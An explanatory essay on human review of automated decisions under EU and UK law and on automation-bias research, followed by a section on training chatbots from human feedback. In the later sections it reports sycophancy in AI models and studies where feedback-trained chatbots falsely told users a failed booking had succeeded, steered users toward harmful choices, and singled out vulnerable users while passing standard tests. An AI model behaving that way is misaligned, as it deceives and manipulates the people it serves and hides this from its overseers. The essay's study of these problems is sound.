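Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Safeguards must still protect the person in these cases. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they include the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

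European regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company escape the article by having an employee click "approve". Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, quotes the regulators' guidance that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The report also lists the practices that mattered to an Austrian court: the organisation trained its advisers to assess people independently, had staff routinely scrutinise the results, kept records, discussed outcomes with the people concerned and offered an independent review.

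The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under these rules to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to explain it.

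In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's removal of drivers from its ride-hailing platform for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

In Uber's next case, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint. Its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) says there was a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the practice lasted from 2018 to 2022, and the fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the process. Uber has stopped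 the practice and appealed.

Nobody had looked at the decisions, so the regulator did not need to settle how much review would have been enough. It had addressed that question in draft guidance the year before, stating that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted.

Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer even if the reviewer catches no mistakes. As Shoosmiths point out, the article's restrictions do not apply to a decision in which a human plays a significant part. The applicant also loses the specific right to demand human intervention, on the assumption that a human has already intervened. That is a reasonable exchange if the reviewer is good, but the article does not require anyone to check how well the reviewer performs.

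In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article to turn the individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. The proposal also says that a company may decide by automated means even if a human could have made the decision.

### A duty to stay aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The act classes many systems that sort job applicants, score borrowers or decide on benefits as high-risk. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

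The article also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. This is an unusual engineering requirement because it concerns what the operator keeps in mind. A provider could try to meet it with a warning in the manual, a training course or a screen that makes agreement less automatic. The act sets no maximum share of errors that an overseer may miss, so an inspector can more easily check whether the warning exists than whether it works.

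A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but McClune (2026) reports in *AI's human in the loop means you* that most companies now have until December 2027. She complains that nobody says exactly how to comply or who the human should be. She also says that companies often give the job to existing staff, or to laid-off senior staff who return as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them.

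### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. The act does not define "meaningful" and requires only that anyone assessing the involvement consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A minister can also declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

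Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about an automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

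Hogan Lovells, another law firm, distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while the decision is being made and determines whether these rules apply, from human *intervention*, which is a safeguard afterwards. The British rules can therefore protect people less when a mediocre reviewer takes part than when there is no reviewer. Someone refused by software alone has four explicit rights, but someone whose reviewer took a meaningful part and missed the error does not have these rights, although they can still rely on general data protection and equality law.

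The same act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An intelligence service would therefore pass if an officer could have stepped in but never did, which should not be enough for a bank to pass its test.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. It expects a trained person to actively review the result before the decision takes effect, and does not count designing the system as review. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says this guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. Arnold & Porter, in *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), expects the code to matter more than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account.

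Many organisations seem to misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions about job applicants, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement".

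Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered the problem in September 2026 and found that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the software had not simply shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and time to act on their view. This matters because a reviewer may privately disagree with the software and still approve everything it produces.

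The committee called for a new law, stronger safeguards on automated decisions and an independent oversight body. But the ICO had told the committee that the privacy challenges were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as reported in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The government's reply was due by 14 November, but the deadline passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

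### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known early test of automation bias, described in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They asked 80 students to steer towards a target in a simple flight simulator while watching a set of gauges. Half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

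When the computer failed to mention an event, students using it missed the event 41 percent of the time. Students without a computer missed only 3 percent of the same events. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, even though they had all the information they needed on the screen to catch the mistake.

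Researchers have tested experts as well as students, who have little to lose in a laboratory. The EU data protection supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a critique of common assumptions, cites an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested cancer-risk category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

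| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most of the misleading cases wrong. No hospital should accept a system that errs in 12 cases out of 40. Radiologists would probably not be more alert with a better system, since operators get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer.

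A reviewer can also do harm by overruling a program when it is right. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. A reviewer corrects 40 percent of its mistakes and overturns 5 percent of its correct decisions. That removes 40 mistakes and adds 45, so the total rises from 100 to 105.

In general, if *a* is the program's accuracy, *d* the share of its mistakes that the reviewer overturns and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns, the final accuracy is

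a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

A reviewer who checks every case improves on the program only if *d*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), a threshold that rises as the program becomes more accurate. For a program that is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At 98 percent the threshold is 49, and the reviewer in the example would roughly triple the number of mistakes.

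Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found this pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically reliable loss.

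The average combines opposite results. Adding the AI improved performance by about 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but adding people reduced it by about 0.54 where the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 percent, people 55 percent and the combination 69 percent, so the people would have done better to accept every answer from the AI.

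These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and many recruited ordinary internet users. Today's models are more accurate, so more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. Combinations of people and models also did worse on decisions, which is the kind of task a reviewer under Article 22 performs, than on creating something such as a text or an image. However, only about a tenth of the results concerned creation.

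Reviewers are supposed to prevent discrimination as well as protect accuracy. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would do so. In the study, 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. One version of the AI discriminated, and another was programmed to be fair.

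The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory version of the AI as the fair one, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair version reduced gender bias in their choices, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers needed guidance on when to override the AI.

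The reviewers may have been unable to see the problem because they read one file at a time. Suppose software shortlists 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. Even a conscientious reviewer who opens one rejected woman's file sees an applicant who missed the list, as half of the men did. Nothing in that file shows that women fare worse. Someone has to count the results across many applicants to find that out.

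### Training, explaining and deciding first

Article 14 assumes that people who know about automation bias will resist it. Skitka's group tested this in a follow-up published in 2000, in which people flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Training that described automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events that the computer did not report. Adding a second crew member reduced neither error, which would be expected if the second check depends heavily on the first.

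In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent in the group whose advice was sound. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

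All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it. The effect was still large after 20 hours of preparation, far more than most office reviewers are likely to get. The AI Act's duty of awareness is worth keeping as an easy precaution, but a company should not treat compliance with it as evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with incentives in another experiment, where they told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors of both kinds. Organisations that judge reviewers by the number of cases they close may not see this benefit, because they make reviewers account for their speed instead.

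Lawmakers and regulators most often suggest explanations as the remedy. The EDPS recommends showing operators how confident the system is and why it reached its result. Yet in the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected whether a human and an AI together did better than the better of the two alone. Gagan Bansal and colleagues suggested a reason in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). In tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school admission questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

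An explanation helps if checking it is easier than doing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), with 731 participants solving mazes. On harder mazes, highlighting the suggested route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because they could easily see where it ran through a wall. A loan officer who reads "income and length of employment lowered this score" has nothing comparable to check. A copy of the payslip beside the income figure would help more than a better description of the model.

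The most direct way to keep a machine's answer from shaping a reviewer's judgment is to hide it until the reviewer has decided. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. They also tested making people wait for the answer or ask for it. These arrangements reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

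In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback to having people form an opinion before they see an AI's. They had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, and some recorded a provisional opinion first. Those radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

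Deciding first did not take them longer. If that holds elsewhere, it removes the main practical objection, that a reviewer who does the whole task saves the organisation nothing. But the study was small, and an X-ray takes much less time to read than a benefits file.

Deciding first also gives the reviewer practice, a benefit these short experiments could not measure. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain the drop. But Bainbridge would have predicted it, and a hospital that relies on doctors to correct the AI has reason to check whether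 they still can.

Of these remedies, having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer has the best evidence for reducing blind agreement. Holding them accountable for accuracy also looks promising. Neither guarantees the high ratio of good to bad corrections needed when the machine is accurate.

### Green's case for overseeing the institution

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks laws should stop relying on reviewers to make bad systems safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some called for meaningful human input. He argued that most people can't perform the oversight these policies assign to them.

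His second objection is that the reviewer makes the system look safer than it is. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the official approves an error, the agency can blame the official. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a similar "illusion of human control", in which people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. Their agreement with Green is more telling because they belong to a large group of researchers trying to make oversight work.

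Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision. If it proposed human oversight as a safeguard, it would need empirical evidence that the oversight works. The public could then examine the case, and a democratic body would have to approve it.

An agency could collect such evidence fairly easily. Airport security services add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A welfare office could mix cases with known answers into its reviewers' work and measure how often they overturn wrong decisions and how often they overturn right ones. These rates are *d* and *f* in the formula above, and the office could use them with the program's own accuracy to work out whether checking every case helps.

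Gaube and colleagues' framework includes both kinds of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, developers monitor the system's performance over many cases, and compliance officers enforce the rules. The first person would miss the shortlist that disadvantages women, but the developers and compliance officers should see it. Britain's human rights committee also leaned towards institutional oversight when it proposed that high-risk systems might need approval before release.

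Institutions can be as passive as reviewers, which is a problem for Green's proposal. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after exams were cancelled, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help, Ofqual demanded non-disclosure agreements. Institutional oversight also failed to stop Robodebt, which went through Cabinet and continued after an investigation by the Ombudsman.

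Green can reply that nobody had to justify either scheme publicly before it began. His argument is strong against using a reviewer as a substitute for testing the system, but weaker as a reason to do without reviewers, because an institution that approves a good system will still make mistakes about individuals, and somebody has to hear from those people.

### Nine jobs for one reviewer

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers rarely say what the person is for. The three American law professors disagree widely about the merits of algorithms, but they agree that lawmakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the headings of Fitts's list, "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers in this trap assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both, when it may combine their weaknesses. For example, the reviewer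 may slow the system down and make its decisions less consistent.

They distinguish nine roles that a person in the loop may serve.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, adjust for unusual situations or counteract bias |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision acceptable |
| Dignitary | Make sure that the person affected is not treated as a mere object |
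| Accountability | Answer for the outcome |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that somebody has attended to them |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job |
| Interface | Help people use the system or deal with it |

The experiments above mostly test the corrective role. A reviewer who fails at it may still perform some other roles well, but the roles can conflict. An official meant to slow down arrests based on face recognition will look inefficient to a manager who wants the official to serve as an interface. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to choose the role, consider the setting, and regulate the whole system of people, machines and organisation, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

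The reviewer's role also determines when they should act. To correct errors, organisations usually have someone check every decision before it takes effect. But in an appeals process, the people affected help select which decisions are reviewed.

Suppose the program that is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 had refused all 1,000 applicants. If 30 percent of the people it wrongly refused appeal, and 5 percent of those it rightly refused, the reviewer receives 30 wrong refusals and 45 right ones. The reviewer who made things worse by checking every case would now correct 12 mistakes and add about two. Real appeals should go even better, because the applicant can bring a payslip or a medical letter that neither the program nor the reviewer had seen.

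In this example, the other 70 people who were wrongly refused never appeal. Some won't have the time or confidence, and others won't know they can. Research by the Dutch data protection authority, which PPC Land also reports, found that nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know about their right to human intervention. Appeals are a good use of reviewers, but the right to appeal doesn't make it acceptable for a system to make many mistakes. The agency should also apply what it learns from a successful appeal to everyone with the same problem, which Robodebt's managers refused to do.

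The argument from dignity applies even if the reviewer corrects nothing. When the Dutch authority announced the Uber fine, its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a computer should not make decisions with major consequences "on its own". A driver who loses an income overnight may want somebody to hear their side and explain the decision, even if it stands. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq doubts that this justifies a general right to a human decision. He argues that a right to a well-designed machine decision may serve people better, since human officials can also be biased and opaque.

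Huq is persuasive about the first decision if the machine is more accurate. An applicant gains no dignity from an official who approves a refusal in ten seconds without speaking to them. But an applicant can have both a well-designed machine decision and a conversation with an official, and the conversation matters most to someone who thinks the machine got their circumstances wrong. The hearing is also a token gesture unless the official has enough time to listen and enough authority to change the result.

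Accountability is the reason most open to abuse. A reviewer's signature identifies somebody to blame, and if that person had no time, information or power, the signature creates a moral crumple zone. The EDPS warns organisations against using a reviewer to deflect responsibility. It suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding alone and design its oversight accordingly.

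That presumption puts responsibility back on the system owner. It is still fair to hold the reviewer responsible for reading the file, considering the applicant's evidence and recording the reasons, but the people who chose the software should answer for how often it is wrong and whether anyone could have noticed its errors in the time they allowed.

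## Training AI on human feedback

Reviewers decide whether a machine's answer should stand. Companies that build chatbots also pay people, called *raters*, to judge answers, but they use those judgments to train the chatbot. The raters' preferences shape what the chatbot tells everyone who uses it.

A chatbot begins as a *language model*, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers. Raters then pick the better of two answers to the same question. A second program, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to score any answer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. They use the reward model in place of raters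 because training needs far more scores than people could supply.

### The rater as a noise level

To turn choices into scores, engineers need a theory of how raters choose. The usual theory says that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB stand for how good the two answers are, and β for how consistently the rater picks the better one. The rater chooses at random if β is zero and almost never picks the worse answer if β is very large. The model therefore represents the person as a level of noise, set by β. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe the general form of this assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, in which people sometimes act against their own interests but are more likely to take an action the better it is for them.

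Suppose 73 percent of raters prefer A. With β = 1, the rule fits if A is better by 1, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73. With β = 2, it fits equally well if A is better by 0.5. The choices determine only the product of β and the gap, so we can't use them to distinguish careful raters who notice a small difference from careless ones who often miss a large one. Engineers commonly leave β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1.

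That is harmless if raters are equally consistent about everything. But suppose they are consistent about style (β = 2) and unsure about medical facts (β = 0.5). A true gap of 1 then looks like a gap of 2 in style and 0.5 in medical accuracy, so the reward model will weight style four times as heavily as accuracy, although the raters care about both equally.

Otherwise, noise does little lasting harm, because it averages out. If each rater has a 55 percent chance of picking the better answer, the worse one will win a majority of 100 comparisons about 13 percent of the time, and will practically never win a majority of 10,000.

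A bias that raters share does not average out, and hiring more raters only makes the estimate of it more precise. If 60 percent of raters prefer a flattering answer to an equally accurate plain one, the reward model learns to score the flattering answer 0.41 higher, the difference that corresponds to a 60 percent preference.

### How training enlarges a bias

Training can make a language model flatter people more often than the raters chose flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the user is wrong. In their idealised version of training, the software multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(k × reward), then rescales the results to add up to one. Here k is the training pressure, which is unrelated to the rater's β.

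If a model originally flatters half the time and flattery adds 0.41 to an answer's score, the trained model flatters 60 percent of the time with k = 1, as often as the raters chose flattery. With k = 5 it flatters 88 percent of the time, and with k = 10, 98 percent. The raters had only a mild preference, but the software optimizes for the highest score, which the flattering answer nearly always has.

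A model that was already confident of the facts changes less. If it originally gave flattering answers 1 percent of the time, k = 5 raises that to about 7 percent.

Training on human feedback doesn't always make a model more flattering at first, even when most raters prefer flattery. Suppose raters compare ten flattering answers with a plain one, preferring nine of them by 60 to 40 but rejecting the tenth, which is grotesque, by 98 to 2. That loss is large enough to make the flattering answers score slightly worse on average than the plain one. Gentle training would then reduce the model's flattery slightly, though strong training would still teach it to give the other nine answers.

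Shapira and colleagues also tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies got a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and more so when there were more replies to pick from. On the remaining questions, the same procedure made it rarer.

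### Goals and mistakes

Even an engineer who knows that raters have a weakness for praise can't separate it from what they really want by observing their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour is enough.

They divide a person into a goal and a *planner*, meaning whatever turns the goal into actions, with all its biases. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the goal and always produces the observed behaviour. Someone who keeps picking the flattering answer could therefore be any of these people:

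| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Is swayed by praise |
| Praise | Chooses well |
| Criticism | Always picks the answer they like less |
| Nothing | Picks the flattering answer out of habit |

Scientists normally choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help in working out what a rater wants, because some absurd explanations, such as that the rater wants nothing, are very short. Another explanation reverses both the rater's goal and the planner, which is the process that turns the goal into actions. It fits just as well and is hardly any longer. An AI that settled on the reversed goal would work against the person it was meant to serve.

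Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. If human brains contain something like goals, the sensible explanation might also be the shortest. Even then, it would be only slightly shorter than its mirror image. They conclude that engineers must add what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

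The assumptions may be modest. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A noise model can't distinguish a student who wanted to finish early and underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish late. Most people would assume the student underestimated the work, because they know that people underestimate how long things take.

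Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the researcher already knows the goal in some of the tasks. Either of these additional assumptions avoids the impossibility in principle. They then tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning an agent's bias from data worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that did the learning was so inexact that its errors outweighed this benefit.

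*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that modeling people's mistakes is worth the effort because a researcher with the right model can learn more about a person's goal from those mistakes. A developer could apply this to raters by including questions with known answers and measuring how often they prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. The developer could then estimate how much flattery raises ratings and subtract that amount from the ratings of flattering answers to other questions. This would work if praise sways raters equally on questions that have no answer key, such as whether to leave a job. Treating the raters' taste for praise as a mistake is reasonable, but it is a judgment the developer makes on their behalf rather than a finding from the data.

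### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

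OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, the new reward weakened the main one, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

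Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions, so the episode fits this conjecture, but too many things changed at once for it to be good evidence.

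OpenAI's checks before the launch looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. That trial was unlikely to expose the model's sycophancy, because it measured users' approval, which the training had just increased. Some expert testers gave a useful warning that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they lacked the power to stop the release. The company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions.

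### What agreement does to users

The withdrawn update was an extreme case of sycophancy, which is common in AI models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people giving advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these writers had, but the models told them they had not in 51 percent of cases.

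In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side readily or did not. On a seven-point scale, those with the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They nonetheless rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version of the study published in *Science* in March 2026 covers about 2,400 participants. One of its authors says in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that a more neutral tone made no difference, so the harm comes from what the AI tells people about their actions.

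Agreement can also keep people from learning that they are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 percent found it, nearly five times the share among those who talked to an ordinary GPT model. The GPT group still became more confident as the rounds went on.

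The best evidence on the other side is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). In the study, 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest, how much to give away and which policies to support. Some then chatted with an AI before deciding, and the rest decided without it. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet the chat moved people away from their leanings and brought opposing sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected opposing sides to move apart.

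The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI, while Cheng and colleagues compared one with a more candid AI. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI even more sycophantic, it also left people closer to their original leanings than the standard version had. A sycophantic AI can therefore be better than none but worse than a candid one. The setting probably matters too, because an AI can supply useful facts about an investment but has only one side's account of a quarrel.

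The studies also disagree less than they seem to about what users like. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and measured how often it agreed with users' stated views in a survey. They also measured how accurately it answered factual questions when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

| Instruction | Agreed with the user's view | Accuracy under pressure |
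|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy with these versions and another 198 use them for help with emails. They found no significant difference in how often the versions changed people's opinions, but users found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Users did not rate the most agreeable version above the one without instructions, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed extra sycophancy less. People seem to like roughly the level of sycophancy in today's models. This should worry developers who want to reduce it, but it is also a reason to doubt that competition will make chatbots ever more servile.

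Users can't easily protect themselves from sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research showing that they seldom notice it as it happens. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with an AI, some under a label warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The label made people trust the AI less, as its sycophancy warranted, but it didn't reliably reduce the AI's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make peace.

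### Changing the user instead of the answer

Approval depends on both the answer and the person reading it. A system rewarded for approval can therefore increase its reward by writing a better answer, or by changing what the person believes, wants or does until they approve of a worse one. This can happen without any intention to manipulate, because training will make replies more common if they happen to leave people easier to please.

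Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a chatbot on user feedback can teach it to deceive and manipulate users. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other models that simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. The simulated users gave bad ratings when they heard about the failure, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking or to talk the user out of the trip.

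In another setting, the chatbot came closer to changing the user. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation assumed that those who did would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried the harmful activity. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic.

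In one experiment, only 2 percent of the users in a therapy-like setting would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. A developer who checked conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13 percent chance of seeing none of the vulnerable ones. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

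Some evidence comes from real users, though it is less direct. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

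In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. Anthropic's researchers also tested a reward model whose training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which has little to gain from such a finding.

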